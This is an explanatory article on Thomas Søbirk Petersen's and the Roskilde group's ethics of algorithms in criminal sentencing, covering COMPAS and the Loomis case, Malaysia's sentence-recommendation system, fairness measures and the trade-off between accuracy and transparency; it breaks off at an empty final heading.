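# Thomas Søbirk Petersen on using algorithms in criminal sentencing

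## Petersen, the Roskilde group and the tools they discuss

Thomas Søbirk Petersen (born 1964) is professor of ethics at Roskilde University in Denmark. Part of his work is on when, if ever, criminal courts may rely on algorithms in deciding how to punish an offender. Courts in several countries already consult such algorithms. Most estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend, and a few propose the sentence itself. Petersen uses the term "algorithm-based sentencing" for supporting a judge with a tool that predicts reoffending.

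According to Roskilde University, Petersen took his doctorate in philosophy at Copenhagen in 2001, came to Roskilde as a postdoctoral researcher in 2005 and has held his present chair since 2019. He sat on the Danish Council of Ethics in 2017 and 2018 and has been a member of the Danish Animal Ethics Council since 2013. He works on the ethics of criminal justice, medicine, business and sport. His publications listed in the philosophy directory PhilPeople include work on egg freezing, organ donation, assisted dying and doping, which he defended in a 2020 book. In many of them, Petersen takes a widely supported argument, sets out its premises and tries to show that one of them fails. In *Why Criminalize?* (2019), he applied this method to five principles for deciding what the state may make a crime.

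Only two of Petersen's publications deal with sentencing algorithms. The first, a 2021 article in the Nordic journal *Etikk i praksis*, uses sentencing as its running example, but its subject is what decision-makers should do when the values in ethical guidelines for AI, such as accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency, conflict. The second is a chapter on accuracy and transparency that he wrote with his Roskilde colleague Jesper Ryberg for the 2022 volume *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*. "Predictions, Dangerousness, and Retributivism" (2014) bears on the same problem, since it is about whether courts may punish some offenders more harshly because they expect them to commit further crimes.

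In related work, Petersen has criticised how employers use criminal records, and in a forthcoming article on doping he and his co-authors argue that using AI to enforce a bad policy more effectively can itself be wrong. That argument would easily apply to a court system that punishes too harshly, though the article is about sport. He appears to have published nothing new on sentencing algorithms since the start of 2025. The university's portal lists half a dozen items of press coverage between October and December 2025 but not their topics.

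### The centre at Roskilde

Petersen and Ryberg now lead the Center for Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence (CenCAI). The Carlsberg Foundation's *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a grant of DKK 21,168,131, with Ryberg as its holder and both men as principal investigators. The centre opened on 1 September 2025 and runs until 31 August 2030. Roskilde University describes it as the first research centre in the world on the ethics of AI in criminal justice. The university's *Center for Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence (CenCAI)* lists the centre's staff as the two leaders, four postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students.

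The group's research questions go well beyond Petersen's own writing. The group asks what it means for one sentencing algorithm to perform better than another, and whether courts may ever use a "black box", a model whose workings nobody can follow. It also asks how to handle biased algorithms, what happens when a populist penal system uses such tools, and whether AI could raise public trust in the courts. Finally, it asks whether a machine could justifiably replace the judge, which is also the subject of *Punishment and artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford handbook that Ryberg edited.

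Ryberg is the sole author of all the journal articles that the university has so far displayed for the centre. He is also the sole author of a chapter on sentencing algorithms in a 2026 Cambridge handbook, which is listed on the page of Roskilde University's *Research Group for Criminal Justice Ethics*. The University of Copenhagen's *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a lecture by him on AI, sentencing and trust for 14 April 2026. The university's longer description of the lecture includes the question of how much trust a judge should place in an AI when making a legal decision. Nothing in this work commits Petersen to Ryberg's answers, so it doesn't show a shared Roskilde position.

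### Risk assessment: COMPAS and the Loomis case

A risk assessment tool uses facts about an offender to score their likelihood of reoffending. Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (2025), traces the method back to 1928, when Ernest Burgess looked for facts about prisoners that correlated with success or failure on parole, tested them on past cases and built a scoring scheme from them. Developers today do much the same with more data. They collect the records of past offenders, note which of them were reconvicted, typically within two years of the end of the sentence, and fit a statistical model to those records.

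In many tools that model is a logistic regression. It gives each fact *x* about the offender a weight *b*, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ))

If the weight on previous arrests is positive, each further arrest raises the estimate. Newer tools use machine learning, which can handle more variables. The inputs usually include age, gender and criminal record, and often housing, schooling, work, family relationships, drug use and attitudes.

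The judge then receives the score in a report. In Britain, a probation officer writes a pre-sentence report that gives the score and recommends a sentence that takes it into account. Ugwudike cites official statistics for 2022 showing that courts imposed immediate custody in 89 per cent of the cases where the report had proposed it. This figure measures agreement with an officer who knows much more than the score, so it cannot show how much the score influenced the officer or the judge.

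The standard American example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation authorities place offenders and plan their treatment. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) details how it came to be used in one sentencing. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis on five counts, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the court dismissed the other counts but "read them in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them when setting the sentence.

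The trial court ordered a presentence investigation, and the resulting report included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis's report listed 21 questions with their answers, including five or more returns to custody while on parole, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and twelve earlier arrests. A bar chart rated his pretrial risk, general risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. Neither he nor the judge could see how the program calculated the scores from the answers, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret.

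Such a bar shows how people with a history similar to the offender's tend to behave, so it can give odd results in a single case. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections gives the example of a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision before. He will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about one case in ten.

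The report on Loomis included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two consecutive sentences totalled six years of confinement and five of supervision after release; the maximum was seventeen and a half years.

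Loomis appealed, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check its accuracy because the method was secret, and that the sentencing court had sentenced him on group data and taken his gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected these arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could at least verify the answers entered into the program and dispute the resulting score, that the score was only one consideration among several, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate.

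The court did, however, limit the tool's use. Judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as decisive on whether supervision would be safe, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains a score must also carry written cautions that the weights are secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population, that it was not developed for sentencing, and that some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.

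It is doubtful that judges can keep to this line. Whether an offender can live safely in the community is often the same question as whether he should go to prison, and the trial judge had cited the score when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court accepted his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The score therefore either made no difference to Loomis's sentence or influenced it in a way that the judgment forbids.

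### Sentence recommendation in Malaysia

Developers train a sentence-recommendation algorithm on past sentences instead of past reconvictions to produce a proposed punishment. The main working example is Malaysian. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), the judiciary built the system with the company Sarawak Information Systems, and a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020. Its purpose was parity, or like sentences for like cases, and it at first covered only drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020).

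The judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. The program compares these with earlier decisions by courts in Sabah and Sarawak and recommends a sentence or range. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes a hearing in which the magistrate clicked a button and read out a recommendation of nine months with an "estimated probability of 52.56%". The percentage seems to express how strongly the past cases supported that sentence; it does not predict what the offender will do. The magistrate then asked the accused whether he still pleaded guilty, and invited both sides to comment on the recommendation before passing sentence.

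Malaysia has described the system to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges", and judges have treated it as one. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reports an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a policy think-tank, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of cases. The institute also considered the training data, from 2014 to 2019, rather limited. The low rate of agreement counts against the fear that judges will simply defer to the machine, although a judge who departs from a recommendation may still choose a sentence closer to it than they otherwise would have.

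Appeals have had different outcomes. In one case, the system proposed ten months for a defendant who had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate gave twelve as a deterrent, and the High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2025 case, the magistrate imposed the ten months the system had recommended, and the offender appealed on the ground that this was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the proper principles.

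### Where courts use the tools

Of the two practices, risk assessment is much more common. Ugwudike lists parts of the Offender Assessment System (OASys) in the United Kingdom, COMPAS in the United States, and two versions of the Level of Service Inventory across Australia, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* lists COMPAS, VPRAI and PSA as tools that American courts use before trial and at sentencing. By 2016, several states, including Kentucky and Ohio, had passed laws that brought risk assessments into sentencing.

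Recent surveys suggest that jurisdictions are not abandoning algorithmic tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe risk tools and sentencing support systems that are in use, being piloted or under debate in various jurisdictions. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) lists risk assessment among the high-stakes uses where the dangers to equity are concentrated. Language models are now available alongside the older tools. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, notes that American courts now encounter programs that are said to summarise records, draft documents and help with legal analysis.

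Sentence recommendation has spread mainly within Malaysia. In July 2021 the federal judiciary announced that it would extend the system in phases to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) found that the extension was still under way in June 2025. Judges have disclosed using the system in only a few reported cases.

Denmark has neither kind of tool, according to Ryberg's account in *Är algoritmer lösningen på domstolarnas resursproblem?*, an article that the Swedish legal publisher Norstedts Juridik published after his 2022 book appeared. The Roskilde philosophers are therefore writing about a choice that Danish courts have not yet made.

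### Desert and good consequences

Whether a risk score is worth having depends on what punishment is for, and philosophers give two main answers. Consequentialists hold that punishment is a harm the state may inflict only because of the good it does, chiefly by preventing crime: it deters, it keeps dangerous people off the streets and it may reform them. Retributivists hold that punishment is justified by what the offender deserves for the crime. They therefore demand proportionality, meaning that the severity of the sentence should match the seriousness of the crime.

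Suppose two men commit the same burglary and are equally to blame, but a reliable tool rates one of them as far more likely to do it again. A consequentialist has a reason to hold that man longer, provided that the crimes this prevents outweigh the harm of the extra months in prison. A strict retributivist would ignore the score, since the two men deserve the same punishment. Some retributivists instead treat desert as an upper limit or a range, and allow predictions to influence the sentence below that limit or within that range.

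In practice, courts tend to pursue several aims at once. The Wisconsin judges cited deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, and gave this range of aims as one reason not to use COMPAS to decide the length of a sentence. They reasoned that the tool measures risk and treatment needs, and that risk has no bearing on how much blame an offender deserves for a past act.

The choice between aims of punishment is less visible in an algorithm that recommends sentences. The algorithm is trained on sentences that judges have imposed, some to give offenders what they deserved, some to deter crime or protect the public, and many no doubt for a mixture of these reasons. Its recommendations reproduce that mixture, though no one has decided that it is the right one.

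## Conflicts between the values a sentencing algorithm should meet

In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) imagines a risk assessment tool that predicts reoffending better than judges do without it. The company that makes the tool will not reveal which facts about the offender it uses or how it weights them. If the company had to reveal this, it would lose its trade secret and stop developing and selling the tool. No open tool is as accurate, so a court would have to choose between accuracy and transparency.

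Guidelines on AI ethics usually include both values, and Petersen cites a count of more than seventy sets of guidelines published within about two years. He takes compliance with a set of guidelines to mean, ideally, violating none of its values. He thinks guidelines are useful because they direct attention to the relevant values and prompt critical discussion. He mentions the worry that companies will pick the principles that suit them, or adopt principles only for show, but leaves it to others. He is concerned that even a conscientious user will not know how to proceed when the values conflict, a problem that few writers on AI ethics had examined.

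### Three kinds of conflict

Petersen calls a clash between different interpretations of one value a conceptual conflict. For example, two people may both oppose discrimination but mean different things by the word. An internal conflict is a clash between two values in the guidelines. It could arise if a tool's construction is partly hidden, but judges pass less racist and sexist sentences with the tool than without it.

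An external conflict is one between a value in the guidelines and a value they leave out. For example, guidelines might require privacy, transparency and non-discrimination but contain nothing about victims' well-being. A tool could respect all three values and still lead courts to release so many defendants on bail that many more people become victims of crime. Petersen says he constructed this case only to show that such a conflict is logically possible, since real guidelines usually include a principle against harm. In his experience on ethics councils, external conflicts easily become internal ones, because the people who wrote the guidelines can add the missing value.

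One of Petersen's other examples does not fit his own definition, under which two values conflict only if nobody can satisfy both. An algorithm that openly discriminates against women is transparent and violates non-discrimination, but its developer could remove the discrimination and keep the algorithm transparent. The secret-tool case involves a conflict only because no open tool is as accurate.

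Petersen argues that if courts refused every tool that creates a conflict between values, we would probably never use AI at all. Refusing a tool would also compromise some of those same values, because the court would go back to less accurate predictions.

Some conflicts disappear once people spell out what the values require. Petersen calls these superficial, and calls a conflict genuine if it remains. He uses the secret tool to illustrate both. If transparency requires that everyone can see the inputs, the conflict is genuine. If it does not, the company might keep its secret from competitors while the court still satisfies both values. (Petersen and Ryberg's later chapter deals with whether the two values really conflict.)

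Specification is easy to abuse, however, because a court could remove almost any conflict by narrowing one value until it no longer conflicts with the other. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS had scored him so that he could challenge the result. He would still get most of what he asked for if transparency meant that a defendant's lawyer or an independent expert could examine the program, but not if only the company's own auditors could.

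### What counts as discrimination

Petersen's main example of a conceptual conflict is non-discrimination. Drawing on the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, he distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. He suggests that direct discrimination can be defined as involving a negative attitude towards a group, such as hate, hostility, stereotyping or neglect. Indirect discrimination disadvantages a group without any such attitude.

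The developers of COMPAS did not enter race as a factor, and they may also have had no negative attitude towards African Americans, although Petersen says he cannot confirm this. The program still uses low income, unemployment, housing in high-crime areas and criminal record, and these lead it to predict reoffending for more African Americans than European Americans. On this account, COMPAS may discriminate indirectly even if nobody involved discriminates directly. Petersen recommends specifying which kind of discrimination a court wants to avoid, so that people at least know what to look for. He grants that this may not settle the matter, because people can still prefer different interpretations and attitudes are hard to observe.

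In *Learning to Discriminate*, a draft of their chapter in the volume that also contains Petersen and Ryberg's, Davies and Douglas (2020) count treating someone less favourably partly because of their race as direct discrimination, whatever the attitude behind it. Suppose a developer who feels no hostility adds race to a tool only because it improves the predictions. Giving people longer sentences on the basis of that tool is direct discrimination on Davies and Douglas's definition, but whether it is on Petersen's depends on whether using race as a predictor amounts to stereotyping.

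Whether discrimination is direct may also depend on what people know about its effects. Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Fossum interviewed for *When algorithms discriminate*, regards the discrimination in American sentencing as indirect because it is unintended. But he adds that supporting the algorithms while knowing that they have unfair consequences for black defendants might be direct discrimination. Petersen's definition can explain why, since it counts neglect as a negative attitude. A program that was indirectly discriminatory when a court adopted it could then become directly discriminatory years later if the court had seen the effects and done nothing.

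Leaving race out of the inputs may achieve little. Davies and Douglas point out that a machine-learning tool with enough data may learn a perfect proxy for race, meaning a combination of other variables that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending. Adding race to such a tool would not change anyone's risk classification. A cruder tool will overstate a group's risk if it accounts for the group's poverty but not for the strong family ties that make its members less likely to reoffend.

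Is using a perfect proxy as wrong as using race? Davies and Douglas answer that it depends on what makes discrimination wrong:

- If the wrong lies in judging people by things they cannot control, both tools are open to the objection, and so are traditional ones, which use factors such as age.
- If the wrong lies in outcomes such as the over-representation of one group among those with the harshest sentences, the two are equally bad because they classify everyone identically. Humiliation could differ, since it depends on what people believe about the tool.
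- If the wrong lies in the disrespect that a practice expresses, the proxy may be as bad as race once people know about it.

They support the last point with an invented story about two towns. The people of Springfield, who are all white, hate the people of Shelbyville without knowing that they are all black. Then they learn this, and also that racism and economic disadvantage drove the black residents out of Springfield generations earlier. If they still say they want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville, the remark now has a racist meaning, even when it comes from someone who has not heard the news. A court that keeps using a tool with a known perfect proxy, and makes no effort to correct its effects, may express the same disrespect. The argument also weakens the objection that corrective measures, such as setting a different risk threshold for each racial group, explicitly take race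 into account. Using the uncorrected tool may be wrong in similar ways and to a similar degree.

### Two measures of fairness

People who agree that indirect discrimination matters still need a way to measure it, and reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 offenders. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags as high-risk go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

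| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| All those whom the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All those who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get one in group A. Let *r* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then

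*f* = *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates. If a tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of the people it flags go on to reoffend, then it must wrongly flag a different share of non-reoffenders in each group, unless it makes no false alarms at all. A developer can equalise the share of non-reoffenders flagged only by letting at least one of the other two shares differ.

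This arithmetic was behind the dispute over COMPAS in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, against 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased. Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same whatever the defendant's race, since 63% of black and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a note on the Columbia Human Rights Law Review's website, concludes that both sides were right under different definitions of fairness, and that nobody could have made the program fair in both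 ways.

Just over half of the black defendants and about two-fifths of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending. As Davies and Douglas note, discriminatory policing can distort such data, so a tool that is equally reliable for both groups by the official record may not be equally reliable about what people actually did.

Some philosophers side with Northpointe and hold that fairness requires only calibration, which means roughly that a given score implies the same probability of reoffending in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that we do not apply this standard elsewhere. In hiring, for example, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. If he is right, fairness cannot consist only of calibration, but this does not show that it consists only of equal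 error rates.

A different complaint is that COMPAS compounds injustice by disadvantaging people for facts that reflect earlier injustice against their group. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that some of this complaint's appeal comes from a separate duty that is easily confused with it.

The dispute is difficult for Petersen's classification to accommodate. He applies the distinction between superficial and genuine conflicts only to conflicts between different values, and he hopes to reduce conceptual conflicts by specifying the value. ProPublica and Northpointe had each specified the value exactly, in numbers, and their specifications still conflicted. Someone has to choose between them, just as with accuracy and transparency in the secret-tool case.

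### Petersen's three answers to genuine conflict

When values genuinely conflict, Petersen prefers to accept that the conflict may be irresolvable. In the secret-tool case, choosing the more accurate tool would then be neither morally better nor worse than choosing a more transparent one. He finds versions of this view in the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who think sometimes neither option is preferable, and in the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, who thinks both may be right.

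One of two problems Petersen raises for this answer is how to tell an irresolvable conflict from one that people have not yet resolved. Hursthouse advises thinking very hard first, but Petersen asks whether an hour of thought is enough or whether it takes ten papers. He settles for a democratic process in which everyone affected has been heard and scholars, the public and parliament have discussed the values.

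The other problem is what to do next, since the courts need some policy. Petersen considers the political philosopher Will Kymlicka's advice to balance the values and check each recommendation against a full list of principles and stakeholders. He finds the terms "balance" and "due weight" unclear, but thinks the advice is better than reasoning without any principles. In a note, he defends tossing a coin, which Hursthouse rejects. He argues that if both choices are right, it should not matter which one we make, and delay may be worse than either.

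A second way to resolve these conflicts is to rank the values, as John Rawls did when he put basic liberties before equality of opportunity. Petersen found no detailed ranking of values such as accuracy and transparency in AI ethics. The closest he found was a 2020 document in which the European Commission described AI as a means to human flourishing, progress and innovation. Petersen reads this as suggesting that these three goals outrank the other values. Such a ranking would not settle conflicts among the three goals or between lower-ranked values such as accuracy and transparency.

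His reading relies heavily on one sentence about what AI is for. The objection also shows only that nobody has produced a complete ranking, which somebody still could. A better reason to doubt a strict ranking is that it gives absurd results. If accuracy came first, a court would have to accept total secrecy whenever it improved prediction even slightly.

The last answer is value monism, the view that only one thing matters in itself. Petersen's example is utilitarianism, on which the court should choose whatever it can expect to maximise well-being. Transparency and privacy then matter as means to well-being. He defends monism against the objection that it departs too far from ordinary morality by pointing out that ordinary morality has been badly wrong before, for instance about slavery. But he thinks monism leaves decision-makers with much the same disputes. Utilitarians disagree about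 what well-being is and about whether publishing an algorithm would increase it, and other people reject utilitarianism altogether.

Petersen concedes that ranking and monism are better in theory at resolving conflicts. He still prefers to accept that some conflicts can't be resolved, because he considers this the most realistic and least problematic approach for people making decisions in a democracy.

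### Ending a conflict and resolving it

Suppose a parliament hears everyone and votes for the secret tool. Judges now have a policy, and the process may give them legitimate authority to follow it. But if the conflict was irresolvable, the vote cannot have shown that accuracy mattered more. Petersen's *Why Criminalize?* supports this point, arguing that even if every state agreed on what to make a crime, they could all be mistaken. Deliberation may reveal facts or arguments that resolve a conflict, but then the conflict was resolvable. Otherwise the vote only ends the dispute, and the defendant who cannot examine his score still has a legitimate complaint.

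Petersen's requirement that all affected parties be heard is also hard to meet here. As he notes in the same book, some American states take the vote away from people with convictions, the people a sentencing tool affects most.

Petersen's case against monism relies heavily on the fact that people would still disagree in practice. That does not show that monism is false, just as disagreement about an offender's guilt does not show that there is no fact about whether the offender is guilty. If disagreement did count against monism, it would also count against Petersen's own view, because people disagree about which conflicts are irresolvable.

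Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, gives an example from within utilitarianism. He imagines a parole board that follows an algorithm's recommendation and refuses to release a Mr Blue. Blue's lawyers appeal to Peter Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal weight. They argue that more years in prison would certainly harm Blue, while the crimes he might commit are only possible. Bracanović then argues that the same principle, read in light of Singer's wider work, supports the algorithms. So people can reach opposite verdicts from a single value, though a monist would say that one side has applied it wrongly.

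Disagreement does matter if Petersen is asking how officials should proceed when they cannot agree. But then monism is not a rival to democratic deliberation. A utilitarian can support deliberation as the procedure likely to do the most good and still believe that one of the two tools is better.

Suppose that neither the secret tool nor the open one is better, and that the secret tool's maker then raises the share of cases it predicts correctly from 70% to 71%. If the two tools had been equal in moral value, the secret one would now be better. But few people who were torn before would think that one percentage point settles the choice. If they are right, the tools were incomparable rather than equal, at least within some range.

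This undermines Petersen's defence of the coin, since both options in the example he gives would promote well-being to the same extent. Because of incomparability, a court could also end up with a worse tool than it started with. It could replace the improved secret tool with the open one, since neither is better, and later replace the open one with the original secret tool for the same reason. Petersen would need a rule against such sequences and an account of how large an improvement must be to settle the choice, but he offers neither.

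Utilitarians do not face this problem, because they hold that two options are equally good only if they produce exactly the same amount of well-being, so any improvement to one makes it better than the other. Petersen has defended a utilitarian principle in another part of criminal justice. In *A Soft Defense of a Utilitarian Principle of Criminalization*, Petersen (2020) argues that the principle is sounder than its reputation suggests and that Douglas Husak's and Victor Tadros's criticisms of it fail. He also argues that the principle rules out laws that backfire, while non-consequentialist theories do not. As an example, he cites a study which found that making drug use in pregnancy a crime led more pregnant women to use drugs, because it deterred them from seeking help.

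Petersen's later objections to monism also apply to this principle. Legislators disagree about what well-being is and how a new criminal offence would affect it, yet he did not treat that as a reason to give up the principle. The two positions are compatible if the 2021 article is only about how officials should handle disagreement. They are much harder to combine if he means that neither tool is morally better, because a utilitarian can accept that only when the two tools' expected effects on well-being are exactly equal. However, his principle is about what the state should make a crime, and someone can accept it without being a utilitarian about sentencing.

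## Whether accuracy and transparency must be traded against each other

In the secret-tool case, Petersen takes a conflict between accuracy and transparency for granted. A year later, in *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency*, Ryberg and Petersen (2022) examined this conflict. Writers on sentencing algorithms often assume that making a tool more transparent makes it less accurate, and vice versa. Ryberg and Petersen argue that even if the two properties do conflict, it does not follow that the conflict matters ethically. They also argue that where it does matter, courts can sometimes resolve it without giving up some of one value to get more of the other.

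The chapter's abstract states these claims without arguing for them, so the arguments that follow are reconstructions and may differ from Ryberg and Petersen's own. On a natural reading, their first claim differs from Petersen's earlier point that some conflicts disappear once people specify the values. A court might be unable to have both full accuracy and full transparency, however it defines them, and still lose nothing morally important by giving up a little of one.

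### An example with 1,000 offenders

Suppose a court can use either of two tools to predict which of 1,000 offenders will reoffend. The opaque tool predicts correctly for 700 of them and the transparent tool for 680. The difference is 20 people, but the tools may disagree about many more. If only the transparent tool is right about *b* offenders, then only the opaque tool is right about *b* + 20, and the two disagree about 2*b* + 20, which can range from 20 to 620.

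If the two tools' predictions differ for 100 offenders, replacing the open tool with the opaque one might correct 60 predictions and make 40 wrong. Fewer than 100 sentences would change, since the judge also considers other things. If the prediction affects the sentence in half of the cases in each group, 50 sentences change, 30 because of a better prediction and 20 because of a worse one. If the judge would have imposed the same sentences anyway, as the judge in the Loomis case said he would have, none change and the extra accuracy achieves nothing. Ryberg (2020), in *Risk-Based Sentencing and Predictive Accuracy*, had already complained that it is often very unclear how a tool's accuracy is supposed to justify its use.

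Whether the changed sentences would be better depends on the kind of mistake each tool makes. Suppose that 390 of the 1,000 offenders reoffend and that the tools perform as follows. The last row is for a court that treats an offender as high-risk only if both tools flag him.

| | Reoffenders flagged (of 390) | Non-reoffenders flagged (of 610) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tool | 200 | 130 | 680 |
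| Opaque tool | 240 | 150 | 700 |
| Both tools must flag | 190 | 120 | 680 |

The opaque tool finds 40 more reoffenders than the open one, but it also flags 20 more people who would not have reoffended. If courts give flagged offenders longer sentences, anyone who thinks lengthening a harmless person's sentence is more than twice as bad as missing a reoffender should prefer the open tool, even before considering transparency. On that view, the 20 extra false alarms outweigh the 40 extra reoffenders found. The number of correct predictions is a poor guide by itself. A rule that nobody will reoffend would be right about 610 of these offenders but would identify none of the other 390.

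The gap may also be due to chance. If the tools gave different predictions for 300 of the 1,000 offenders, a gap of 20 or more would occur in about one test in four even if the tools were equally accurate. If they gave different predictions for only 100, it would occur in about one test in eighteen.

This is enough to support the first claim, that a technical conflict does not by itself establish an ethical one, but it doesn't show that small gaps are usually harmless. In a country that sentences 100,000 people a year, the same gap means 2,000 more correct predictions, which could matter a great deal if many of the additional reoffenders identified were violent.

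### What an offender loses

The switch improves the prediction for 60 people, but all 1,000 lose the chance to see the model. How much this matters to them depends on what they would have used it for. An offender who wants to correct a mistake in his record needs to see the answers entered about him, which Loomis could do. To find out whether the mistake mattered, he also needs the model's weights, since one wrongly recorded arrest might raise his score a lot or hardly at all. He also needs the weights to object that the tool counts something it should ignore, or to learn which changes in his life would lower his score.

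Some of these uses would make the predictions more accurate. If offenders and their lawyers used the open model to find enough wrong entries to correct 20 more predictions in every 1,000, it would be as accurate as the closed one. A test on historical records would not measure this effect, because nobody contests the entries in such a test.

In *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, his solo chapter in the same volume, Ryberg (2022) examines what the problem of opacity is. He finds it striking how often people raise the problem and how seldom they explain it. Starting from the older debate about why judges should give reasons, he argues that valuing such openness in judges does not commit someone to any view about the transparency of algorithms. For comparison (the example is not Ryberg's), a judge can explain that she ordered treatment because a blood test showed drug use, and nobody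 thinks her reasons are incomplete because she didn't explain the chemistry of the test.

The comparison has limits, since a blood test measures something about the offender himself, while a risk score is based on how people like him have tended to behave. Ryberg thinks there are strong reasons for algorithmic transparency, although he says the field lacks empirical research. So his chapter only partly supports the first claim. Opacity may do no harm when disclosing the hidden details would serve none of the purposes that make transparency valuable, but he thinks those purposes are real. Researchers could test some of them, for instance by checking whether defendants who see the weights find more errors than those who see only the answers.

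Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) go further and argue that transparency is the wrong thing to ask for. People want it for procedural fairness, trustworthiness, and the ability to contest decisions and plan around them. Muralidharan and Savulescu think an algorithm serves these goals better if it is justifiable, meaning that it can help people understand why its decision is correct. A company could publish every number in a huge model, for example, without helping a defendant understand why he received a high score.

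If they are right, a loss of transparency matters only when it also takes away this kind of understanding, and that supports the first claim. But a court might then have to choose between accuracy and justifiability, which could be just as hard. It is also unclear what a correct decision is when the output is a probability. If a tool estimates that someone has a 70% chance of reoffending and he never does, the estimate may still have been good. And a good estimate does not justify a longer sentence unless risk is a proper ground for punishment.

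### Whether judges are any more transparent

How much a tool's opacity matters also depends on what the tool replaces. In the title of his chapter in *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Ryberg and Roberts (2022), Vincent Chiao asks whether human judges are more transparent than algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022) describe his general approach as comparing computers with the courts we had before them, not with an ideal that no court has achieved.

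Judges who sentence without an algorithm still make predictions, often from experience they would struggle to put into words. The reasons they give may not be what led to their decisions. A tester can run the same case through even an opaque program repeatedly, changing only the offender's age to see whether it affects the result, but no one can repeat a case with the same judge in this way. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think we demand more explanation from algorithms than from judges or doctors because we wrongly believe we understand human decisions.

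All this weakens the case for having judges sentence without algorithms, but it does little to justify the opaque tool in the example. The alternative there is an open tool, and the fact that judges' thinking is hidden is no reason to prefer an opaque tool to one everyone can read. A judge's stated reasons are also useful even when they are incomplete, because an appeal court can reject a sentence if the reasons given for it are bad.

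Van Wingerden and Plesničar accept that an incremental improvement on present practice can be worthwhile, but object that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach. That seems too strong for some cases, because a tool that was both more accurate and easier to examine than a judge would be better in both respects, whatever the ideal. Their objection is much stronger when a change improves one thing and worsens another, the kind of case Ryberg and Petersen discuss. *Punished by Algorithm*, a book Oxford University Press has announced for January 2027, will also compare the opacity of algorithms with that of human decisions.

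### Do simple models predict less well?

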